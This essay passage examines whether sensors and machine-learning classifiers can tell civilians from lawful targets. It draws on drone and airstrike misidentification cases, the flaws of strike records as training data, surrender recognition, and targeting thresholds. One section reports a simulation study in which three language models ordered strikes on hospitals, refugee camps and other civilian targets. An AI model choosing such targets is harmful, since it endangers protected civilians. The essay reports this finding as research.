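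Part of the problem was that the crew counted the men in the convoy as "military-aged males", which describes only sex and approximate age. Most groups of civilian travellers include such men, so counting them could not show whether the convoy was civilian. The presence of women and children was better evidence that it was, but they were harder to make out on the video. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children. The transcript shows the crew disputing this, and the description later changed to "adolescents", whom the people planning the strike could regard as possible fighters. The crew also took the travellers' stop to pray as a sign that they were Taliban, although nearly everyone in Afghanistan is Muslim.

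Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction from the inquiry's records, illustrates the pressure to reach a verdict. At 5.31 that morning the commander of an AC-130, a gunship supporting the troops, warned that he was running out of fuel and could stay only five more minutes without a target. The controller on the ground said, "We really need PID to start dropping." The controller was treating PID, or positive identification, as something to obtain so that the attack could go ahead. The ground commander decided to wait, and the gunship left, but the search for PID continued through the Predator's camera. *Compliance trap* (Holder, 2022) uses the incident to argue that treating compliance with the law as the key to protecting civilians is detached from how soldiers achieve compliance in practice. The radio exchange gives that argument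 some support, because a requirement to identify the target protects people less when those applying it are looking for a reason to attack.

American assessments of the later air war against Islamic State contain similar readings of everyday behaviour. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the first such document that the reporter Azmat Khan obtained described people opening gates as an "ISIS tactic". The military had also filmed the area during the hottest hours of the day and noted no women or children outside. Families stay indoors in that heat, so the footage gave little indication of who was in the buildings.

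### Information that did not reach the people firing

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship crew attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, that was on the US military's no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the centre, had given US officials its exact coordinates, and the list recorded them correctly. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* concludes that the crew had no ready access to the list during the strike.

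The crew were supporting American special forces and Afghan troops, and their intended target was an insurgent-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that November that the coordinates had led the crew's sensors to an open field. The crew then searched nearby for a building that fitted the verbal description and picked the hospital, which roughly did. After an exchange with the ground force, they turned their weapons back to the hospital. It had no red cross or red crescent that they could readily see at night.

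They opened fire at 2.08 a.m. MSF staff began alerting American officials at 2.19, but the message had to pass through several levels of command, and the special forces commander did not stop the attack until 2.38. The inquiry found that at least 30 people died, while MSF counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). The investigators blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures. Sixteen service members faced possible administrative or disciplinary action. Campbell concluded that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, though he did not call the failures a war crime.

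If the intelligence about the insurgents' building was right, the crew applied an accurate description to the wrong place rather than misjudging anyone's conduct. They needed the hospital's coordinates more than the sharper picture of it that a better camera might have given them.

On 15 December 2023, three hostages who had escaped their captors in Gaza, Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka, approached Israeli troops in the Shejaiya district, shirtless and carrying a white cloth on a stick. A soldier took them for militants, and the troops killed two of them. The third ran into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the soldiers to hold their fire, but when the man came out, a soldier who had not heard the order shot him. The Israeli military's inquiry found that a camera on an army dog had recorded hostages' voices five days earlier, and that troops had seen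 written appeals for help on a nearby building but suspected a trap. It concluded that the army had failed to rescue the hostages, and that the soldiers had acted without malice.

Article 41 also protects fighters who are surrendering, so the white cloth should have counted even if the men had been militants. The label "militant" was not enough on its own to make them lawful targets.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

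Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber at the city's airport killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans. According to Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August 2021, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound and followed it for the rest of the day.

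The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation. A New York Times account in the NZ Herald describes how the analysts interpreted his errands. At 11.19 a.m. at least two men unloaded jugs from the car at the organisation's headquarters. The commanders did not know what the building was, and they had reports that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the analysts thought they saw men loading explosives, but the military later decided these were probably water canisters. Shortly before five the car pulled into a courtyard off a busy street, and a drone fired a Hellfire missile at it.

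The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to CIVIC, the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound. CBS News reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that nobody noticed the child at the time. Said called the strike "an honest mistake". The official *Fact sheet investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) states that he found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

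Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence so that it supports what one already believes. A little arithmetic shows how it can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each new observation changes the odds that a driver is a bomber as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if he is a bomber ÷ probability of the observation if he is not)

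Suppose the odds that the driver is a bomber start at 1 to 99, a probability of one per cent, and he then makes six stops to load or unload containers. If an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to make such stops, the probability stays at one per cent. But if the analysts, already suspicious, treat each stop as twice as likely for a bomber, they double the odds six times. The odds become 64 to 99, a probability of about 39 per cent, although nothing they saw distinguished a bomber from an aid worker. The figures are invented, but the pattern resembles the Kabul surveillance, where analysts interpreted each errand in light of their suspicion, and the errand then seemed to support it. Watching for longer can therefore make analysts more confident without making them more likely to be right.

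Said warned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" strike, which commanders had ordered in a hurry and under severe threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The objection is persuasive because the Uruzgan crew had made much the same mistake eleven years earlier, when there was no evacuation to defend. Said has a point about the pressure, which probably made people less willing to wait, but pressure does not explain why eight hours of surveillance failed to establish that a building the car visited twice was an aid organisation's office.

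### How much of the harm comes from misidentification?

Case studies cannot show how common such errors are, but Crootof reports that experts studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The other incidents had different causes, such as a weapon that missed or a blast that reached civilians near a lawful target, and better recognition of the target would not necessarily have prevented them.

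The statistic counts incidents rather than deaths, and only incidents that somebody reported and investigators could explain. It also does not measure how likely a strike is to hit the wrong people. Suppose 100 strikes harm civilians, 50 of them because of misidentification. If the force carried out 10,000 strikes, it misidentified civilians in at least 0.5 per cent of them. If it carried out 500, the rate is at least 10 per cent. An army that wants to compare its soldiers with a classifier needs the total number of decisions as well as the number of known mistakes.

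Through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit, Khan obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and The New York Times analysed them. In one case American forces mistook a car for a bomb. The strike killed Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting in the car, and three other civilians. In Ramadi in November 2015, forces struck a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a position they attributed to Islamic State. A military review found that the object was a child. Neither case led to a finding of wrongdoing.

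The archive is large, but it is not a random sample of strikes. A file exists only where somebody alleged that civilians had been harmed, so a strike that killed a family and left nobody to report it may not appear. The contents also depend on how hard the military looked. The files are therefore much better evidence of how errors happen than of how often they happen.

### Strike records as training data

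An army that wanted to train a classifier to recognise lawful targets might use its records of past strikes, which combine sensor data with a verdict on the person or object. But in several of these cases the first verdict was wrong. Twenty-five minutes after firing, the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that they had shot down an F-14, and the regional task force soon confirmed the kill. Almost eight hours after the attack, the task force still reported a "probable F-14", and noted in the same message that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. In its first briefing on the Kabul strike, which CNN (2021) broadcast, the Pentagon described the car as "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat" and treated explosions after the impact as evidence of what it had been carrying.

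The authorities do not always correct such entries quickly, even when their own staff have doubts. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that within three hours of the Kabul strike, analysts believed it had killed three children. The military had said publicly that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. The US Department of Defense did not announce until 17 September that the strike had killed ten civilians.

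Sometimes a rule for counting the dead may classify civilians as combatants. The journalists Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Director of National Intelligence denied in 2016 that the government counted all such men as combatants. Such a rule would treat the failure to investigate a man's death as evidence that the strike was accurate.

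The effect on an accuracy figure is easy to calculate. If an army records every strike as correct until someone proves otherwise, then:

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that investigators discover

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on civilians, and investigators discover 20 of the mistakes. The true error rate is 10 per cent, but the records show 2 per cent. The 80 undiscovered mistakes remain in the files as confirmed hits on lawful targets, and a model trained on them will learn to give the same label to similar people.

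Testing the model against the same files will not reveal the problem. A perfect classifier would disagree with the files on those 80 strikes and score 92 per cent, while one that reproduced every undiscovered mistake would score 100 per cent, so developers relying on this test would pick the classifier that endangers civilians.

More data would not necessarily help, because these false labels are not random. If soldiers tend to mistake water canisters for explosives, the mislabelled strikes will tend to involve people carrying water canisters, and a larger archive will contain the same association. Errors are also easier to discover in some places than in others. In Kabul, reporters found security-camera footage from before the strike. Many villages have no security cameras and few visiting reporters, so errors there are more likely to stay recorded as successes.

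The files also leave out most of the people soldiers decided to spare. If a drone crew watches a man with a spade and lets him go, usually nobody finds out whether he was a farmer, so the files gain no confirmed example of a protected person. None of the inquiries describes a classifier trained on strike records. An army that trained one could avoid some of these problems by labelling unverified strikes "unknown" and collecting separate, checked examples of civilians.

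It would also have to check the measurements attached to each label. On the evening of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* reported that its target had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Several of the crew remembered the same figure. The ship's tapes show that the airliner was at 13,500 feet and still climbing when the missile struck it. Fogarty traced one crewman's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading from 33 seconds later, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea.

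## Can a machine tell from sensor data who is protected?

The tapes of the *Vincennes* recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, but not whether it was a civilian aircraft, because no instrument can measure that. Instruments can't measure whether a person is protected either. A camera can register a warm, upright figure, and software can detect that it is carrying something shaped like a rifle. But whether an enemy may attack the figure depends on facts such as which organisation the person belongs to, what they do in it and sometimes what they intend.

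| What a sensor can register | What decides the person's status | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Membership of armed forces, or direct participation in hostilities | A shepherd may carry a rifle, and a staff officer may not |
| A uniform | Whether a combatant may still be attacked | Medics, chaplains and wounded soldiers wear uniforms too |
| A red cross or red crescent | Whether the person or place really serves the wounded | Medical staff may have no emblem, and fighters may misuse one |
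| Raised hands or a motionless body | Intention to surrender, or incapacity | A fighter can feign either |
| Journeys and meetings | A continuous combat function | A fighter's doctor visits the same houses |

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that uniforms and distinctive signs often make it fairly straightforward to tell who is protected. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities are much harder to recognise. Of the three conditions for direct participation in the Red Cross guidance, Vestner thinks an observer can establish harm and direct causation objectively, and that only the belligerent nexus depends on what the person seems to intend. That is optimistic about causation, because a camera can show that a teacher on a roof is holding a telephone, but whether she is helping to direct an ambush depends on what she says in the call.

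Vestner expects armies to deal with this by inferring participation from behaviour. They would define in advance which actions count, much as in "signature strikes", which target unidentified people whose activities fit a profile. He thinks armies will either disregard intentions or infer them from what sensors can observe, making the law more objective in practice. This forecast is plausible, but an army doesn't change the treaty's criteria by programming different ones, so its software could match every behaviour on its list perfectly and still direct fire at civilians. The Uruzgan crew made this kind of mistake when they interpreted the travellers' prayers.

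### Why "civilian" has no appearance of its own

The Protocol defines civilians by exclusion. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, summarises the definition as "All other people are civilians". Under this definition, civilians include a bride, a bus driver, a smuggler and a retired general.

This matters for learned perception because a model learns whatever the training examples under one label have in common. Pictures labelled "tank" share tracks, a hull and a turret, but pictures labelled "civilian" share only what the people who collected them happened to photograph. If most show families in markets by day, the model may associate the label with crowds, children and sunlight. A man walking home alone at dusk has none of these features but is still a civilian.

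In 2012, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey similarly argued that a programmer can write an instruction not to shoot civilians, but the instruction is useless without a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply, and the Protocol supplies only a negative one. Machine learning has since removed the need to write definitions by hand, but someone must still decide which examples to label as civilians.

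### Two designs

Developers can train a model to classify every person as either a "fighter" or a "civilian". Alternatively, they can build a detector that flags a person only on positive evidence that the person is a lawful target, and treat everyone else as protected.

The difference shows most clearly with a person who resembles nobody in the training data. A two-class model typically computes a number for each class, *z_f* for fighter and *z_c* for civilian, and turns them into a score that depends only on the gap between them:

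p(fighter) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_f − z_c)))

The civilian score is 1 minus the fighter score. Suppose a surveyor with a tripod over his shoulder matches neither class well, with invented values of −2 for *z_f* and −4 for *z_c*. Because the gap is 2, the model gives him a score of 0.88 for "fighter", even though he isn't a good match for that class. A detector that used only the −2, with the logistic function described earlier, would give him a score of 0.12. A real detector also learns from examples of people who are not targets, so it can go wrong with unfamiliar people too. But a person does not have to resemble a "typical civilian" to get a low score from it.

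The detector fits Article 50(1) better because nobody has to look like a civilian to count as one. A person in a blurred image stays protected, just as a visibly unarmed man does. The legal result depends on how users treat people the software cannot classify. Users can therefore bring a two-class model closer to the rule by treating everyone as a civilian unless the fighter score is very high. Designers can also add a third class, "unknown", provided that users protect everyone in it.

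Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), who work at German military institutions, reach the same conclusion in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, which proposes ways for weapons to recognise people who must be spared. Most such people carry no emblem, so the task becomes "the recognition of combatants and the excluding of every other person". Under one proposal, which needs no image recognition, manufacturers would fit every hand-held weapon with a radio tag, and an attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected.

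The tags illustrate how the detector design can fail:

- **The evidence can be true and still point to the wrong person.** A shepherd's tagged rifle would mark him as a target, and so would the sidearm that a medic may lawfully carry.
- **Fighters can remove the evidence.** Anyone who tore off the tag would become untouchable, so the scheme needs every state to take part and to refit the weapons it already has, as Hinck and colleagues acknowledge.
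- **The evidence can be out of date.** A soldier who has been shot and is lying unconscious beside his tagged rifle still gives off the signal of a lawful target.

The unconscious soldier is the most serious case, because better detection of fighters does not protect him. The detector would correctly classify him as a soldier, and Article 41, unlike Article 50(1), does not presume that he is protected when there is doubt. The software would therefore need a further stage that looks for surrender, wounds and medical duties. That stage would reverse the default, so a person whose signs of surrender go undetected would remain a target.

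### People with guns, tools and children

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) sketches a rule that a weapon might use to find enemy troops. The weapon would count as a soldier every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection characteristic of a firearm. Sparrow, a philosopher who is mostly critical of autonomous weapons, suggests that a machine might manage this, but adds that it is not enough because the weapon must also detect nearby civilians.

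The rule might work tolerably well on a battlefield that civilians have left. In a farming district, it would flag hunters, night watchmen and shepherds, even if the radar never mistook a spade for a rifle. It would also miss a fighter who had put down his gun to bury a bomb. A more accurate sensor cannot correct either error, because both come from using possession of a weapon as a substitute for membership or conduct.

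How well software finds armed people from the air is a separate question, and the tests of aerial detectors described earlier do not resolve it. A useful test would also have to include people carrying tools, tripods and crutches, because a detector that only has to tell rifles from empty hands has an easier task than the drone crew above the village.

Article 50 makes no mention of age, so a child is a civilian on the same terms as an adult. In practice, nearly every child an attacker sees is protected, so looking like a child is very strong evidence of protected status. But aerial sensors often fail to show a person's age, as they did in Ramadi and Uruzgan. From above, a camera sees mainly a head and shoulders, and a boy of thirteen can be as tall as a small man. Users of a system that sorted people into "child" and "military-aged male" would repeat the Uruzgan crew's error if they took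 the second label to mean "fighter". Online services now try to judge age from a face at close range, which is a different task.

### Surrender

Sparrow accepts that machines will sometimes distinguish soldiers from civilians accurately but argues that they may still fail to recognise surrender. A detector can find a person in a single image, but to recognise surrender it must also establish what the person is doing, such as dropping a weapon, leaving cover or raising their hands. The signals vary from country to country, and ships and tanks have to use different ones from people.

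Sparrow finds three intentions behind the signals of surrender. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and place themselves in the enemy's power, they intend the enemy to perceive this, and they intend to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention is needed because surrender works like a promise or a declaration. A sincere signal changes the person's status, and from then on nobody may attack them.

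Fighters can pretend to surrender, which is a form of perfidy, the abuse of legal protection to gain a military advantage. Troops could easily defeat a weapon that accepted every white flag by raising one whenever it arrived and fighting again when it left, but a weapon that rejected doubtful flags would kill people who were really surrendering. Sparrow adds that an autonomous weapon, unlike human soldiers, probably cannot take prisoners. Even people who surrender to it sincerely may therefore end up free, and after a reasonable time they would be within their rights to fight again. If their enemies then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, the practice of surrendering to machines breaks down.

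Some of this is out of date. In 2015 Sparrow thought that even the best software could not reliably recognise objects from a moving system in natural light, and that recognising surrender might stay difficult for decades. Recognition has improved enormously since then. The argument about intentions has held up better, although it also applies to people. The Israeli soldiers who shot three hostages in Gaza could see a white cloth, and troops had already dismissed written appeals for help as a possible trap.

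Sparrow distinguishes three standards for how good a machine has to be: actual human performance, reasonable care, and near perfection. Suppose that out of every 100 people who surrender, soldiers in the field attack ten, and that soldiers who took every reasonable care would attack four. A machine that attacks six meets the first standard and saves four lives, but it fails the second and falls far short of the third. People who judge weapons by their consequences will accept the machine, but those who think surrendering soldiers have a right to reasonable care will reject it, because an army owes them the same care when it sends a robot. Sparrow does not choose between the standards, but suspects that machines will take some time to meet even the lowest.

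He also examines ways around the problem. An army could require the weapon to ask a person for permission, but it would have to ask before every attack, because a weapon that asked only when it detected a possible surrender would still attack people whose surrender it had missed. Asking every time would mean the weapon was no longer autonomous and could not operate without a radio link. An army could instead let it fire only on people who are themselves firing, since they have plainly not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting whenever it came near, which is legal. Restricting it to unmanned targets would avoid the problem but remove most of its military value.

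Sparrow's conclusion depends on how long a weapon takes to strike after launch. If it strikes quickly, its targets have little opportunity to surrender, and he thinks its inability to recognise surrender need not rule out its use. A missile fired from a distance by a human crew has the same limitation. If a weapon searches for targets on its own for hours, people have many chances to surrender, and it may fail to detect any who do.

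### Wounds and disability

A wounded soldier may make no signal. Vestner mentions a relatively objective test, under which a combatant is *hors de combat* if he needs medical assistance and commits no hostile act. A machine can check sensor data for hostile acts. The need for medical assistance is harder to detect, because a person lying still may be unconscious, dead, asleep or waiting in ambush.

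Hinck and colleagues reproduce drone images from recent wars that show how hard it is to tell wounded or dead soldiers from soldiers in hiding, who remain lawful targets. They suggest using pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in an image and classifies the posture, and training it on ordinary and infrared footage from social media and military archives. They do not test the idea. Labelling the footage would also be hard, because a short clip seldom shows whether the man on the ground was dying or hiding, and the drone operator who posted it has a motive to describe him as a fighter.

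Better recognition would also help only if attackers want to use it. Hinck and colleagues cite footage from the war in Ukraine in which an operator watching through a drone's camera drops grenades on an apparently injured soldier.

Disability can make a protected person harder to recognise. A thermal camera may show a crutch or a white cane as a long thin object, and a prosthetic arm as a limb colder than the rest of the body. A deaf man does not stop when soldiers shout, and a woman with cerebral palsy may move in a way that is rare in the software's training data. The risk is particularly high during surrender, because a model trained on people who drop a rifle and raise both hands may not recognise the same intention in somebody who has one arm or cannot stand up.

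In a 2022 report on artificial intelligence to the Human Rights Council, Gerard Quinn, then the United Nations special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, warned that autonomous weapons could fail to identify disabled civilians. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who studied bias in military AI in 2025, treat such uneven performance between groups as a matter of compliance with the law of war as well as fairness.

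An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for disabled people. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 civilians, 100 of whom use a mobility aid, the software mistakes 40 of those 100 for fighters, along with 99 of the other 9,900, or one per cent. A buyer who sees only the overall error rate of 1.39 per cent will not learn that the rate for people who use mobility aids is 40 per cent. An army can find this out only if it tests with disabled people and reports their results separately.

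### Emblems, and machines that only say no

Protective emblems are the easiest case for a trained model because they were designed to be recognised. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran a standard detection program, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. The program drew boxes around tents and trucks, and separate boxes around the red crosses on them. A simple rule could then classify a tent as marked if its box contained a cross.

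The same researchers describe trials on recognising surrender. Their example images show the program labelling a person with a white flag, someone with their hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. They suggest tracking a person over time, from holding a gun to discarding it and raising their hands, which would come closer to recognising the act of surrender than a single frame can. The correct detections show that the task is possible, but an army would also need to know how many emblems or surrendering people the program missed and how often it wrongly detected a red cross on a lawful target, which the images don't show.

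Even a perfect detector would work only if the emblem were visible. Dust or darkness can hide a red cross, and Devitt and colleagues point out that an infrared sensor, which many aircraft use, may not distinguish its colour from the background. Hinck and colleagues therefore propose adding radio and radar beacons. An approaching weapon would locate the beacon, check its position against a database of protected sites and exchange a signal with the building before breaking off the attack. An enemy could jam the beacons or protect itself with a false one, and a false radio signal is harder to document than a red cross painted on an ammunition store. Wounded soldiers and mobile medics also could not carry such equipment.

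Devitt and colleagues build on emblem detection with a broader proposal called "MinAI", a minimally just machine. It would only identify what it is forbidden to attack, such as protected symbols, protected places and basic signs of surrender, and then stop or question the attack. They contrast it with "MaxAI", which would also decide when force is permissible and which they regard as a remote prospect. They describe MinAI as a safety net that sometimes catches a mistake and takes nothing away from what a careful person would do.

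If crews would wrongly approve 20 attacks on marked or surrendering people without the machine, and it catches 60 per cent of them, 8 get through. But if crews come to rely on the machine and check less carefully, they may wrongly approve more attacks. If that number rises to 50, the same machine would miss 20, as many as would have gone ahead without it.

The lack of a warning from MinAI does not show that a person is a lawful target. Most civilians display no emblem and make no gesture of surrender, so MinAI has nothing to detect. If a commander treated the lack of a warning as clearance to fire, people would have to prove that they were protected, which is the opposite of what Article 50(1) requires. MinAI is useful only as an extra check on an attack that people have already verified by other means.

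### Language models given a choice of targets

Armies are also considering general-purpose language models as planning aids. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three of them, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, would choose targets in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Five more were strikes on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and armies. Each model played 30 simulations, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

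All three models ordered strikes on civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent, which would correspond to 5 and 20 of a model's 30 simulations. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use strike a casualty estimate based on past attacks. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so the models ordered more harmful strikes as the crisis went on.

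A simulation allows at most 252 actions, since six nations can each take up to three in each of 14 turns. If the nations used every one, 3.47 strikes would be about 1.4 per cent of the total, and the share would be larger if they took fewer actions. Even 1.4 per cent matters, because an army cannot tolerate even rare attacks on hospitals. The fourfold difference between models is probably the more useful finding, since it implies that an army's choice of supplier is also a decision about civilian risk. Newer models have replaced all three, and the results do not apply to them.

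The experiment also did not test perception. The list labeled the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so no model had to identify it. The models made bad choices, and a planning system that could identify every civilian in view could make the same ones.

### Would machines spare more people?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that machines could eventually tell who is protected. A robot does not panic or seek revenge, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Sparrow reports that Arkin would judge robots against the actual conduct of soldiers. Much of the support for his argument comes from the record of that conduct. Larry Lewis, a co-author of the MinAI proposal, has analysed civilian casualties from recent wars, and the proposal cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, the vast majority of which resulted from human error.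 The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also defends autonomous weapons, calling their design a further step towards less brutal warfare "despite their very real limitations".

Arkin's argument depends on self-preservation explaining more mistakes than it does. The drone crew watching the Uruzgan convoy was safe at an air base in Nevada, and the analysts who followed a white Corolla around Kabul were not in its path, but both groups misinterpreted what they saw. In Kunduz the crew searched in the wrong place, and a robot given the same coordinates and building description might have done so too.

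Critics such as Sharkey doubt that machines can tell who is protected at all. The strong form of this doubt is hard to defend, because software recognises tanks, emblems and raised hands, and people also fail to read intentions. Sparrow makes a more careful argument, accepting that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in principle do whatever people do, but denying that a machine that reliably recognises soldiers can therefore reliably recognise those who have surrendered.

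The evidence of human error is a good reason to let software search for red crosses, children and white flags that a tired crew has overlooked, and to make it easy for the software to stop an attack. This doesn't require handing over the decision to kill. A weapon that selects people on its own has to get the whole judgement right, including membership, conduct and intention, and Lewis's casualty reviews contain no data on machine performance to compare with the human record. Arkin may turn out to be right, but on present evidence the case for protective software is much stronger than the case for autonomous weapons that target people.

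### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants states to prohibit such weapons. Governments have negotiated about them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the treaty's group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This description does not distinguish weapons that target radars from weapons that target people.

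The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), written for the group's final session in August and September, proposed two additions. The first would ban any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", meaning inherently military things such as warships, not a house that fighters happen to be using. Earlier drafts by the group's chair included this limit. In a briefing the same month, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed a ban on anti-personnel systems among the issues the experts were not discussing.

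The treaty's members ended their meeting on 21 November with a pledge to hold further talks, aiming to develop new rules within two years. They left open whether any such rules would be binding. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

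Even if states adopted both of the ICRC's additions, some hard cases would remain. The crew of a tank can surrender, and a weapon permitted to attack tanks would still have to detect the surrender. The ban also would not apply to software that recommends people as targets and leaves the decision to a commander, which is how most machine-made labels are now used in attacks.

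## How sure should a system be before it treats someone as a target?

Software that recommends people as targets needs a threshold, and the Protocol does not supply one. Decision theory gives a way to calculate one from the harm each kind of error does. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the method for classifiers in general, with examples from banking.

The rule is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target, *C* the cost of missed protection (here, attacking someone who is protected) and *M* the cost of mistaken protection (sparing a lawful target). Correct decisions cost nothing. An attack is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is p × M. Attacking therefore has the lower expected cost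 only if

(1 − p) × C < p × M

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

If killing a protected person is 10 times as bad as sparing a fighter, a system should treat someone as a target only if the probability that they are a fighter is above 10/11, or 0.909. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 100/101, or 0.990. Setting the threshold requires someone to judge how much worse the first harm is than the second, but not to assign an absolute value to a life.

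It can therefore be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although it is probably legitimate. If wrongly attacking a person is 100 times as bad as wrongly sparing one, an attacker would have to spare a man who is 95 per cent likely to be a fighter.

The formula also works in reverse. A threshold of *t* treats killing a civilian as t / (1 − t) times as bad as sparing a fighter. Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. A threshold of 0.8 treats killing a civilian as four times as bad. An army that keeps its supplier's default threshold has accepted the ratio it implies, even if nobody discussed it.

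Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A planner might count a fighter's future attacks twice, once as a cost of sparing him and again as a benefit of killing him, since his death would prevent them. At a true ratio of 10, this mistake lowers the threshold from 0.909 to 0.833.

The formula also needs a real probability. A model is calibrated if, among the people it scores at 0.9, about nine in ten are fighters. Elkan notes that some simple classifiers give scores far too close to 0 or 1, even when they rank cases in the right order. A calibrated model can also lose its calibration in use. The score of 0.71 on the drone operator's screen has a different problem, because it is the probability that the object on the figure's shoulder is a rifle, not that the figure is a fighter. Suppose that score is accurate, half the people who carry rifles in the district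 are fighters, and nobody without a rifle is. The probability that the figure is a fighter is only about 0.36.

### Two settings for the same 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people live in a district and 200 of them are fighters. A model flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians. It flags more civilians (490) than fighters (180) because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1. A stricter setting that flags 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of the civilians would flag 120 fighters and about 10 civilians.

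| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Civilians flagged | 490 | about 10 |
| Fighters missed | 20 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 27% | 92% |

The looser setting finds 60 more fighters than the stricter one and flags 480 more civilians. If every flag led to an attack, the looser setting would do less harm overall only if sparing a fighter were more than eight times as bad as killing a civilian.

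The model's precision is the share of flagged people who really are fighters. At the stricter setting it is 92 per cent, slightly above the threshold of 90.9 per cent for a cost ratio of 10. But precision is an average over all 130 flagged people, so some of them may still fall below the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 130 are carrying rocket launchers and 99 of those are fighters, while the other 30 are men with rifles, of whom 21 are fighters. The totals are still 120 fighters and 10 civilians, but each man with a rifle has only a 70 per cent chance of being a fighter, so a commander who applies the threshold should spare all 30.

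Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected for attack, and so continues until someone or something has identified that target. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon knows at most how well it performs on a category of targets. Sari concludes that the officer cannot fully meet the duty at that point, whereas the ICRC suggests that it has to be met before launch. If both are right, an army could not lawfully use a weapon that finds its own targets within a category.

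### When a model declines to answer

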